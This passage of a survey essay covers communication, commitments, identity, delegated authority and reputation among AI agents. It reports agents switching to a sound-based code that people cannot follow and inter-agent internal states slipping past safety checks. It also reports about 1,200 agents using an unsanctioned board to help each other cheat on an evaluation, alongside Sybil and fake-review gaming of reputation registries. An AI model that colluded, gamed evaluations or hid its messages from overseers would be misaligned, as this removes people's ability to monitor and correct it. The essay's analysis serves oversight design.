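A single organisation can upgrade all its agents in one weekend, but separate organisations upgrade on their own schedules. The software kits for different programming languages are also released at different times. The JavaScript kit reached general release for version 1.0 four months after the specification was final. An early version of the Java kit dropped support for 0.3, and its developers explained on the website of Quarkus, a Java software project, that they had done so deliberately.

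### Speech acts and beliefs that nobody can check

Suppose both agents run the same version and every field arrives intact. The supplier's agent writes, "We can do 500 by the 20th." This could be a forecast, an offer or a binding acceptance, and A2A messages have no standard field to show which.

Earlier researchers tried to put that distinction into the message itself. They drew on speech act theory, which treats speaking as a way of acting. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football referee, who makes something a foul by calling it one, which a player can't do by shouting the same word.

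The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of an American defence research programme that began in the late 1980s. It labelled each message with an act, such as telling or asking. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later developed its own agent communication language, FIPA-ACL. According to *The Civilization Framework* (2026), FIPA-ACL standardised 22 acts and gave each one formal preconditions and an intended effect.

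Those preconditions concerned the sender's mind. Roughly, an agent may *inform* another that 500 units are in stock only if it believes this and does not believe that the other agent already knows. The intended effect is for the receiver to believe it too. Even an honest agent can break this rule. A supplier's agent does so if it repeats an agreed price just to confirm it, because it knows the buyer already has that information.

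Checking whether agents follow the rule is a deeper problem. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, asked whether an independent observer could determine that an agent conforms to a language's definitions. For FIPA-ACL, the observer would have to show that a program believes a statement whenever it sends that statement as an *inform*, but nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs to an arbitrary program. Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, similarly objected that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built differently by different people.

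A year later, Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, offered a partial repair. He replaced belief with a notion of knowledge that refers only to the states of programs:

*Kᵢφ* holds in state *u* if and only if *φ* holds in every state *v* such that *u* ~ᵢ *v*

Here *φ* is a statement, and *u* ~ᵢ *v* means that agent *i* has the same information in states *u* and *v*. Let *φ* be "500 units are in stock", and suppose the supplier's stock record can lag behind the warehouse. Then there is a possible state in which the record shows 500 units but the shelves are empty. The agent cannot tell that state from the true one, so it does not know *φ*, and it breaks the rule if it informs the buyer of *φ*.

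This definition is precise, but to apply it an observer needs a model of every program in the system and the states each can reach. The buyer has no such model of the supplier's agent, which A2A treats as opaque by design. Even the supplier could not produce one for an agent built on a large language model, which has too many possible states to list.

Neither KQML nor FIPA-ACL became the common language of commercial software. KQML split into dialects, so agents from different projects could not interpret each other's messages. FIPA-ACL required extensive shared vocabularies, and its small set of standard acts rarely matched a particular business's needs. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) describes how developers consequently added undocumented meanings to the standard acts. Two suppliers could both accept a *request* and mean different things by accepting it.

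The lack of a test for beliefs probably did not cause this failure alone. A2A has spread quickly without a formal theory of meaning, so companies will evidently adopt a standard they cannot fully verify. Verification matters more when something goes wrong and the two sides disagree about what they agreed to.

### Commitments that both sides can check

Singh's alternative was to define a message by the public commitments it creates or changes. Researchers write a commitment as

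C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. The supplier's offer to deliver if the buyer pays is C(supplier, buyer, payment, delivery). The commitment doesn't depend on what either agent believes, so it exists even if the supplier's agent sends the offer by mistake.

The commitment then moves through a life cycle, which *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out. Suppose the supplier offers 500 units for $2,000, with payment due by the 10th and delivery by the 20th:

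| Event | State of the supplier's commitment |
|---|---|
| The supplier's agent sends the offer | Conditional |
| The 10th passes without payment | Expired |
| The supplier withdraws before payment | Terminated |
| The buyer pays on time | Detached: the supplier now owes delivery unconditionally |
| All 500 units arrive by the 20th | Satisfied |
| The 20th passes without delivery, or the supplier cancels after payment | Violated |

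An observer with the messages can work out who promised what, to whom, and on what condition. But no message between the agents can prove that the pallets arrived, so the parties need to agree in advance which records will count as proof, such as a bank's confirmation of payment and a carrier's signed receipt. If the agreed records are themselves messages, an auditor can follow the commitment from start to finish without access to either agent's model.

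The two sides can still disagree if messages cross. Suppose the supplier's agent withdraws the offer at 10:00 and the buyer's agent pays at 10:01, before receiving the withdrawal. The supplier counts the commitment as terminated, while the buyer counts it as detached. The two sides could settle this case with a rule that a withdrawal takes effect only when the buyer's agent acknowledges it, although the supplier would then have to honour any payment that arrives before the acknowledgement.

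Conditions can also cause a deadlock. If the buyer's agent answers with C(buyer, supplier, delivery, payment), each side owes something only after the other has acted, so both could wait forever without violating anything. One of them has to accept an unconditional duty. For example, the buyer could agree to pay by the 10th whether or not the units have arrived.

Commitments give agents more freedom than a fixed script. Yolum and Singh, in *Commitment Machines*, define each state of a protocol by the commitments that hold in it, and agents can reason about how to reach a state where nobody owes anything. A script might require a request, quote, acceptance, payment and delivery, in that order. If a trusted customer pays in advance or the supplier ships early, the agents depart from the script without breaking a commitment.

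Commitments also need to name the right debtor. *The Civilization Framework* objects that even the most developed recent systems treat agents as the parties to commitments, which leaves open who must honor them. A supplier can delete its agent the day after taking payment, so the debtor should be the supplier, as the agent's principal. The buyer then needs some proof that the agent had authority to bind the supplier.

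Developers have started to use commitments with agents built on language models. One such design, *G2CP* (2026), replaces free-form requests with operations on a shared graph of facts. Both agents refer to the same numbered item in the graph, so they don't need to work out whether "the 40 mm seal" and "part 7731" are the same thing. But they have to agree on the graph and keep it up to date. FIPA's shared vocabularies required similar work.

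### What free text does to both approaches

Most agents built on language models now write to each other in ordinary prose instead of structured languages. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes this as a trade-off in which MCP and A2A give up most of FIPA's formal precision for ordinary web technology and simple discovery. A language model now interprets descriptions that FIPA would have expressed in logic. An agent can therefore deal with a supplier whose catalogue format it has never seen, but nobody can verify in advance how it will read the catalogue.

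Free text adds a second problem to the one Wooldridge found in FIPA's approach. The sender chooses the label, which may not fit the text. A message marked *inform* might read "500 units are yours if you pay today", which is an offer. A language model's account of its own beliefs does not help, because "I believe we have 500 in stock" is another message that an observer cannot check against the model's internal state.

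Commitments are better suited to free text, but somebody must first translate the text into a commitment. The buyer might record "We should be able to get 500 to you by the 20th" as a firm promise, while the supplier records it as a forecast. A third model could act as referee, but *MAESTRO* found that model judges can disagree about identical inputs, which suggests that the referee's reading would also be open to dispute.

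The safest arrangement is for the agents to negotiate the purchase in prose, then exchange a structured record with the parties, part number, quantity, price and dates, and treat only that record as binding. A2A already allows this, since a message can hold both text and structured data. Both companies still have to define the terms that matter. If the supplier sells the part in boxes of ten, "500 units" could mean 500 seals or 5,000.

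Few standards help agents notice that kind of ambiguity. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) compared 18 protocols and found most of them fairly mature at moving messages. Only a few, including A2A, gave relatively explicit support for clarifying requests, aligning context or verifying meaning. The others left these tasks to each application.

A2A is rated better partly because of features like the "input required" state, which gives the supplier's agent a standard way to stop and ask. But the agent has to realise that it should ask. The supervisor in Cemri and colleagues' failed logins didn't realise this, and neither did the booking agent in the Sydney example.

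### Messages that people cannot read

People can check what a message means only if they, or software they trust, can read it. Prose is slow and wordy for machines, so some researchers want to replace it. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that communication between agents should not centre on imitating human conversation.

One replacement for text is to pass a model's internal state directly to another model. As a language model reads text, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache, which another model can sometimes use. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that internal states can carry a thousand to ten thousand times as much information per step as words. The method needs access to both models' internals, so it suits agents within one organisation much better than those of a buyer and a supplier with different vendors.

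More capacity does not always improve the work. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an audit that separated the effect of an internal message's specific content from the effect of receiving any message at all. These effects could be positive for a model of one size and negative for another. The paper also describes a 2025 demonstration in which two agents recognised each other as machines and switched from speech to a sound-based code, so a bystander could no longer follow the conversation.

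*Beyond tokens* reports that the field has settled on a compromise in which agents use natural language where people need oversight and internal states for intermediate signals. This would keep the final order for 500 units readable, but errors spread from agent to agent through the intermediate messages. If the stock agent passes a wrong figure to the pricing agent as an internal state, a reviewer sees only a fluent order at the end. *LCGuard* (2026) notes that safety mechanisms usually check generated text or tool actions, so they do not constrain what agents transmit internally. It proposes altering the shared cache to make private information harder to recover, but this does not make the messages readable.

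Agents can also develop a code through training. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reviews systems in which agents learn to communicate by working on a task together. Their codes tend to be compressed and efficient, since nothing in the training rewards human understanding. Researchers have built translators for such codes, and these work better when the agents' task is varied enough to push the code closer to natural language. But the translators sometimes invent details, so a translated log that reads "500 units" would be weak evidence of what the agents had agreed.

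Models may not need to train together to share an encoding. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) explores whether a prompt can get models to invent a compact encoding that other models can read.

A model's language may also drift when nobody intends it to develop a code. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers a program can check. The paper proves that ordinary training on example texts can shift a model's language only by a finite amount, while this method has no such limit. It also proves that limiting the drift limits the reward the model can expect. In its experiments, language drifted more under reinforcement learning than under training on examples when the task was new to the model. Models trained from the same base on the same task drifted in different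 directions.

Drift may be small in practice even without a limit, and the experiments measured single models rather than messages between agents, so it is unknown how far the messages of deployed agents have drifted. Dealing with strangers probably slows drift, because a supplier's agent that wrote in a private shorthand would lose orders. A population of copies inside one company has no such check, so its operator should periodically test whether people can still follow the agents' messages.

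Current agents can misbehave in readable language. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to help each other cheat on an evaluation, and investigators could reconstruct how they did it from transcripts and messages.

A message can conform to A2A and still be unreadable to people, because its parts can hold any bytes. A buyer can exclude models' internal states by listing the formats it accepts, such as plain text, but this still allows text that only another model can decipher. A readability rule therefore has to come from the organisations that run the agents.

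### Five protocols and six governance functions

The purchase involves two agents and one bargain. Larger populations also need ways to decide things together, such as whether to admit a new supplier. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined how far five protocols provide for this, as of June 2026. They looked for six functions:

- membership: admitting and removing participants and assigning roles
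- deliberation: structured argument, with turns, challenges and responses
- voting: combining preferences under rules such as a quorum
- dissent preservation: keeping minority positions in the record of a decision
- human escalation: conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person
- audit: tamper-evident logs from which someone can reconstruct a decision.

A protocol earned two points for fully supporting a function and one for partly supporting it, for a maximum of 12. No protocol fully supported any of them:

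| Protocol | Functions partly supported | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Membership | 1 |
| ACP | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Membership, audit | 2 |

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. ACP is listed separately, although it had merged into A2A the year before. None of the five included voting, a way to preserve dissent, or escalation to a human.

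Kang and Diponegoro illustrate the gap with five agents that must decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. One agent challenges a claim for lack of evidence, and the agents cast sealed votes. The record keeps the objector's reasons, and the decision goes to a vice-president if average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A can carry all these messages as content, but a standard A2A server does not implement voting, so it would not reject a second vote from the same agent.

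Some of the scores are stricter than they need to be. A2A's "input required" state and a similar MCP feature let an agent or a tool stop and ask for human input. Kang and Diponegoro mark human escalation as absent from both protocols because neither defines when a decision must go to a person with authority. By their own criteria, a way to request human input could count as partial support even without such rules, which would raise each score to 2. In A2A, the "user" who supplies the input may be another agent, so even the higher score would not mean that a person is involved.

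Kang and Diponegoro also found that nobody had proposed or built a governance extension for A2A, but that no longer seems to be true. T-Systems' *Agent Docs*, the documentation for a commercial agent platform, lists an A2A extension called "governed execution" and marks it as required, so clients must comply with it to use the agent. The name alone is not evidence that it covers voting or dissent.

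### Whether the six functions are enough

Kang and Diponegoro argue that these functions are necessary and sufficient for governance. They treat norm enforcement as part of deliberation and voting, reputation as a prerequisite, resource allocation as an outcome of decisions, and payments as part of a different layer.

The order for 500 units is a hard case for this argument. Suppose a marketplace has all six functions, and a supplier takes the buyer's $2,000 and delivers nothing. The members can debate the breach, vote that the supplier is at fault, record its objection, involve a person and log every step, but the buyer still has no units and no refund. Somebody needs the power to return the money or penalize the supplier in some other way, and a vote does not give anyone that power. The members could remove the supplier's agent, but its operator could return with a new one.

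Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), one of the sources for Kang and Diponegoro's list, counts graduated sanctions and accessible ways to resolve disputes among the features of lasting institutions. Their list omits both, along with proof that an agent may bind its principal and any means of stopping agents while a decision is pending. The six functions may be enough for a group that only has to reach and record decisions, but not to govern agents that move money and goods.

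Not every population needs all six either. A buyer and a supplier can trade under a clear contract without voting. A company can give one manager the final say over its agents and still have sound governance. When agents do vote, copies of the same model may share the flaw the vote was supposed to catch.

Defenders of the current standards can reply that a protocol should just deliver messages reliably and leave governance to a layer above. A2A serves two-party purchases, hospital networks and internal coding teams, which need very different rules. A voting procedure in the core standard would burden users who never vote, and changing it later could break working systems, as the move to version 1.0 did.

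Kang and Diponegoro agree with much of this. They describe governance as a missing layer above the protocols, and accept that systems can work without support in the protocol itself. But they worry that every application will build its own version, so that one company's software can't interpret another's record of a vote or an escalation.

The two positions are compatible if the upper layer uses shared, optional extensions. A marketplace could require an extension for sealed votes, and a supplier that only takes orders could ignore it. The case for a common format is stronger for commitments than for voting, because almost every transaction between organisations creates commitments and both sides have to read them the same way. A short shared record of debtor, creditor, condition and obligation would let the buyer and the supplier agree on what they had promised, even if they govern their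 agents differently.

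## Identity, delegated authority and reputation

A record of who owes what is useful only if the creditor can find the debtor. Before relying on a stranger's agent, a principal needs to know which agent it is, whom it acts for and how it has behaved. Each question needs its own evidence, because even conclusive proof of an agent's identity does not show that it has authority to spend its owner's money.

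### Which agent is this?

Most proposals start with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which serves as its identifier. To check the identifier, a hotel's system sends a random number, the agent's software signs it with the private key, and the hotel tests the signature against the public key. This test shows only that the signer has the private key, so anyone who copies or steals the key can also pass.

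A cryptographic key alone does not identify a person or company that can be sued over an agent's actions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that markets admit an agent only after registering its key in a central directory and verifying its owner's legal identity. The rule would also cover agents that other agents create. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls linking an agent to a legal identity "identity binding" and compares it with the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers.

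One owner may run the same agent in a thousand instances, so the hotel also has to know what the identifier refers to. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent configured from it, and the single running process. Two processes can share a model and a configuration, yet a malicious web page may have hijacked only one of them. Existing software can issue each process a short-lived certificate, though this doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. Otsuka and colleagues consider issuing these certificates the most mature part of agent identity.

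Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for instances, where an instance is roughly one user's session with its history. Each ID would also hold or link to other information, such as past incidents, safety certificates and the instances that created this one. They suggest these rules for companies that run agents for users:

| Event | Identifier |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new session | New |
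| A user reloads a saved session | Keeps the old one |
| A session splits into two branches | One new identifier for each branch, linked to the original |
| Several instances form a composite | New, linked to its parts |
| A user fine-tunes the model | New identifier for the system, linked to the old system |

If one agent creates twenty others to make scam calls, investigators could use the links to trace any of the callers to the original agent and its user. But a user can break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session, and a company may be unable to detect this without inspecting what its users write.

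To detect edits to an agent, Baxi (2026) proposes in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* that each agent be registered with a hash of its architecture and weights, a short fingerprint that changes whenever they do. Any edit to the model would then void the agent's certification. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) treats the agent's program as its identity and ties that identity to an operator who passes a biometric check. A working prototype exists. Neither method would necessarily detect a hijacking, because a malicious web page can redirect an agent without altering its weights or program.

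Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret codes that give software access to a service.

### A chain of grants

Once the hotel knows which agent it is dealing with, it needs evidence of the agent's authority. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action.

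The authority delegated to an agent is usually narrower and shorter-lived than ownership of the agent. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice owns a trading agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When the permission expires, the agent can no longer trade, but Alice is still its accountable owner.

Agents can also pass authority on. Suppose a traveller lets a trip agent spend $800 on a visit to Lisbon. The trip agent gives $300 of this to a hotel agent, which hires another company's booking agent:

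| Grant | From | To | Permitted action | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traveller | Trip agent | Book travel and lodging for the Lisbon trip | $800 | Friday, 18:00 |
| 2 | Trip agent | Hotel agent | Book a Lisbon hotel for the trip | $300 | Friday, 12:00 |
| 3 | Hotel agent | Booking agent | Book three nights at one named hotel | $280 | Thursday, 18:00 |

If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of actions that the grants permit, then

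*S*₃ ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁

When one agent delegates authority to another, it must grant only permissions that it was given itself. Engineers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation." For example, a hotel agent that has no authority to buy flights can't give that authority to a booking agent.

The hotel needs a way to check this. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a valid chain as one that starts with a human, where the recipient of each grant issues the next one and each grant contains a hash of its parent. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a check that works back from the last grant to the first. At each step, it verifies that the signature is valid, that the grant stays within its parent's limits, and that nobody has revoked it. If the hotel agent tried to issue a $400 grant from its $300, the system would reject it as malformed.

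For money, however, the subset rule is not enough. The trip agent could give $300 to the hotel agent and $700 to a flight agent. Both amounts are below $800, but together they come to $1,000. Each agent's budget therefore needs a second condition:

own spending + total of grants to others ≤ amount received

After giving the hotel agent $300, the trip agent has $500 left to spend or pass on. Someone, such as a card issuer that approves each payment, also has to keep a running total. Otherwise the booking agent could present its $280 grant to two hotels at the same time, and both would find it valid.

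Some actions are safe separately but not together. An agent may need to read a traveller's passport and to send messages to strangers, but if it reads the passport first, it could leak the details in a message. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews systems that address this by tracking what an agent has already done. One of them, *Bounded Agents*, keeps a session history and a budget, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions.

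An agent can hold a valid grant of authority and still misunderstand the request. In Reid and colleagues' example, a booking agent bought a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. It could have had full authority to do so. A grant limited to economy fares from the traveller's home airport would have blocked the purchase, but the traveller would have had to think of those limits in advance.

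### Taking authority back

If the traveller cancels the trip on Wednesday, revoking the first grant must also invalidate the other two. Otherwise, the booking agent could still reserve the room. Stopping the agents themselves is a separate task, because revocation only invalidates the grants.

The hotel could ask a central service about every grant before accepting it. This catches a cancellation at once, but it adds delay and requires the service to be online. Alternatively, each grant can carry its own limits and signatures, so that agents can narrow it and hotels can check it without contacting the issuer. A hotel that checks a grant this way cannot know whether the traveller has just cancelled it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists this problem, known as offline revocation, as one that researchers are still working on.

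Short expiry times limit the damage. If the traveller's software renews the first grant every ten minutes, and no grant can outlast its parent, the whole chain expires within ten minutes of a cancellation. But an agent that makes a booking every ten seconds could make up to 60 bookings in that time.

In at least one running system, the identity platform described in *xChk* (2026), deleting an agent also revokes all the agents registered beneath it and their API keys. The platform finds those agents through registered parent links, but the chain of authority comes from a separate record that the platform does not build from those links. An outside agent that received authority without being registered as a child could therefore escape revocation. This could happen with the booking agent in Lisbon, which belongs to another company.

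Revoking too much access is also a risk. If the booking agent also works for the traveller's employer, cancelling the holiday should not cancel business trips. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that revokes individual links instead of whole agents. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains. For this to be safe, the remaining chain must cover only the employer's trips.

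### Where current systems lose track

Many apps already obtain limited permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to another without sharing a password. Otsuka and colleagues find that it handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them. *AIP* (2026) states that when one agent delegates to another, no mechanism verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second's, or records the delegation.

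According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), an OAuth extension called token exchange can record who acted for whom, but the infrastructure does not narrow the authority at each step. A log could therefore correctly show that the booking agent acted for the hotel agent, which acted for the trip agent, even though the booking agent had access to the full $800. A2A does not fill this gap, because a signed Agent Card protects an agent's description and leaves authorisation to other systems.

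The trip agent may also be unable to see what the booking agent does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that the hotel agent should monitor the booking agent and send the trip agent signed reports. The trip agent would depend on the hotel agent's ability to check the booking agent, and an outside body could certify that ability. But the signature proves only who wrote the report, and a hotel agent that chose a bad booking agent has a reason not to report it.

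Authority can also outlast the session in which a user gave it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on organisations to decide whether an agent's credentials should expire, transfer to someone else or require fresh approval when the session ends. It also recommends that they verify an agent again when its underlying model changes.

### Reputation without a trusted issuer

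A valid chain of grants shows the hotel that the booking agent may pay, but it does not show the traveller whether the agent does its job well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* distinguishes reputation, the public record of an agent's reliability, from trust, a principal's own judgement about a particular task. Based on the same record, a principal might trust an agent to buy a $20 museum ticket but not to place a $20,000 order. An agent can also improve its record by accepting only easy jobs.

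A signed statement from someone who saw an agent's work is one source of evidence about that agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a marketplace could certify that an agent completed a sale, and the agent could show this certificate to later buyers. These buyers can check the signature, but they still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to check them. One researcher found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

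Many agent platforms offer no such record. Kang and Diponegoro report that Amazon's agent registry for businesses, AgentCore, handles authorisation and audit logs but provides no reputation system based on agents' behaviour.

ERC-8004 is designed to provide reputation without a trusted issuer. It has three registries, for identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and feedback record up to 13 May on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use on any of the three blockchains.

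| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

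Most of the 173,473 registrations were thus placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to any description of the agent. An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell. Feedback is tied to that token, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

### Many false identities

The flagged reviewers point to an old weakness, the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities and poses as a crowd. John Douceur described the attack in a 2002 paper and argued that it is almost always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. ERC-8004 stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a second account.

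Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove a common owner, because one service may fund many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task.

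The scoring method makes false reviews especially powerful. The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would help, but not enough. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect scores needed to reach a threshold *τ* is

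*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 needs 20 more perfect scores to raise its average to 90, and submitting them would cost about five cents on Base. The median rated agent needed only one perfect score. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of one rating. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lost money because of a manipulated score.

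An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required an agent to authorise each client before the client could rate it. The draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks would still be possible, since an owner could authorise false clients, and left filtering reviewers to outside services. The deployed version doesn't require this authorisation. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account.

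Evidence of payment is weaker than it sounds, because an owner can pay their own agent from another account and lose only the fees. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, warned that if payment becomes proof of credibility, big spenders will look trustworthy. It also warned that whoever runs the best filters could become a gatekeeper.

### When a fresh start pays

A dishonest owner can also discard a bad record by taking a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in the 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. If new names are free, people have good reason to distrust every newcomer, so honest newcomers suffer for the behaviour of cheats.

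Suppose an owner cheats a customer, abandons the agent's identity and registers a new one. This pays if

*G* > *E* + *L*

If customers discover all cheating, it pays only when *G* > *E* + *L*, where *G* is the gain from cheating, *E* is the cost of entry, and *L* is the income the owner loses while rebuilding trust. Suppose an established agent earns $50 a day, a new one earns $10, and building a good record takes 30 days, so *L* = 30 × $40 = $1,200. If registration costs $1, cheating pays only when the gain exceeds $1,201. If customers discover half of all cheating, the threshold falls to about $600, because the owner keeps the gain either way and loses the $1,201 only half the time.

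Fake reviews weaken this deterrent. If an owner can use them to build a good record in one day, *L* falls to $40, and cheating is profitable whenever the gain exceeds about $41. An owner who has already prepared spare identities with good records loses almost nothing by switching. An operator therefore can't treat fake reviews and fresh starts as separate problems.

A higher entry fee would restore the deterrent, but honest newcomers would pay it too. Raising the threshold from $41 back to $1,201 would require adding $1,160 to the fee, which is 116 days' income for a newcomer and about 23 days' for an established agent. A deposit that the owner forfeits only for misconduct is fairer, but a small operator still has to raise the money.

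Binding agents to legal owners addresses the problem more directly. Owners could not escape a bad reputation by giving an agent a new key, because the registry would link that key to their earlier record. The rule would be hardest on sole traders, however, since a richer owner can form a new company whenever an old one gets a bad reputation.

### Accountability, privacy and small operators

An agent can be tied to its owner without making the owner's name public. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when needed, for instance for legal action. This protects the owner from curious businesses, such as a hotel where the agent books a room, but not from a breach of the intermediary's database or a government that demands access to it. Chan, Wei and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

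Even an identifier with no name attached can reveal a lot. If the traveller's agent shows the same identifier to a hotel, a pharmacy and a political group, those organisations can combine their records, much as advertisers do with cookies. To avoid this, the traveller could use a new identifier for each purchase. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends a simple, registration-free type of identifier for temporary agents. But an agent that changes its identifier cannot carry its reputation with it.

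Proof of personhood uses methods such as iris scans or networks of people who vouch for one another to show that a unique human is behind an account without revealing who it is. A registry could then count one vote per person, however many agents that person runs. This would make false reviews much harder to produce, but a cheated customer still couldn't identify anyone to sue.

A service that accepts only IDs from large AI companies would also shut out small operators who run agents on their own computers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates for websites, as a model for a service for agents. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, focused on high-stakes uses such as large financial transactions. Services could slow down agents without IDs, but should still let them in.

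The need for a name also depends on who bears the risk. If the booking agent pays $280 in advance from a valid grant, the hotel has its money and does not need to know who the traveller is. A supplier that ships 500 units on credit needs a legal owner it can pursue, as does a buyer that pays before delivery.

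## Rules, incentives and sanctions

A registry that links agents to their legal owners lets a wronged party find someone to hold responsible. The parties also need rules that define what counts as a wrong, and agents need a reason to follow those rules.

### Preventing, punishing and revising

Suppose a marketplace wants to stop agents from spending more than their principals allow. Its payment software can decline every transaction over the limit, which makes overspending impossible. Researchers call this regimentation. The marketplace could instead let the payment through, check the accounts later and charge the agent's owner a penalty, which is called enforcement. If the limit blocks too many legitimate purchases, the marketplace needs a procedure for changing it, which researchers call meta-governance.

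Regimentation blocks forbidden acts, so there are no violators to catch or penalise, but the software has to recognise the act before it takes effect. It can easily recognise a payment of $801 against a limit of $800, but collusion is much harder to detect. If two sellers gradually stop competing for each other's customers, each decision to sell a little less is legal, and only the pattern over many rounds looks suspicious. A rule against collusion therefore depends mostly on enforcement after the fact.

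Enforcement also leaves room for exceptions. An agent that is about to miss a hospital delivery may have a good reason to exceed its spending limit, and its owner can explain the breach afterwards. A payment system that blocks every transaction over the limit can't make such an exception.

### From social laws to electronic institutions

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, asked what rules a designer could choose in advance so that programs written by different people could coexist. They applied the idea to mobile robots. For example, if every robot in a warehouse keeps to the right of the aisle, two robots that meet can pass without negotiating. The rule limits each robot's freedom but lets it plan its route without predicting what the others will do.

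A designer can also restrict robots too much. Closing half the aisles would reduce collisions but could leave a robot unable to reach a new delivery point. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore looked for the smallest set of constraints under which agents can still achieve their goals. An agent with more freedom can adapt to changes in its abilities or goals without interfering with the others.

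This theory assumed that agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that when each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for agents to follow some laws. Social laws on their own therefore suit singular governance, where one organisation can build obedience into every agent. In federated and open settings, agents need another reason to comply.

In the early 2000s, researchers began to move rules out of the agents and into software between them, which they called an electronic institution. Its designer specifies the roles agents can take, the stages of an interaction, and the messages each role may send at each stage. In an auction, for example, the software can discard a bid from an unregistered agent, regardless of how that agent works internally. AMELI, a 2004 system, ran such institutions as a service while agents interacted. A2A applies the same idea on a small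 scale when it rejects a request to cancel a completed task.

An electronic institution suits agents built on language models because it doesn't depend on the agents' internals. It can block a message that breaks the format, but it may not detect when two bidders have agreed in advance who will win. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes detecting violations as a persistent bottleneck in this line of research.

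### One rule in the ADICO grammar

Before software can enforce a rule, somebody has to write it precisely. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), split such statements into five parts known as ADICO: attribute, deontic, aim, condition and "or else". Later researchers added the object that the action affects. This is how Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write one of their rules against collusion between firms:

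| Part | Question | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who? | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | Must |
| Aim | Do what? | Choose independently |
| Object | To what? | The quantity it makes of each product |
| Condition | When? | When a detector finds signs of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | What follows a breach? | The firm moves from "active" to "warning" |

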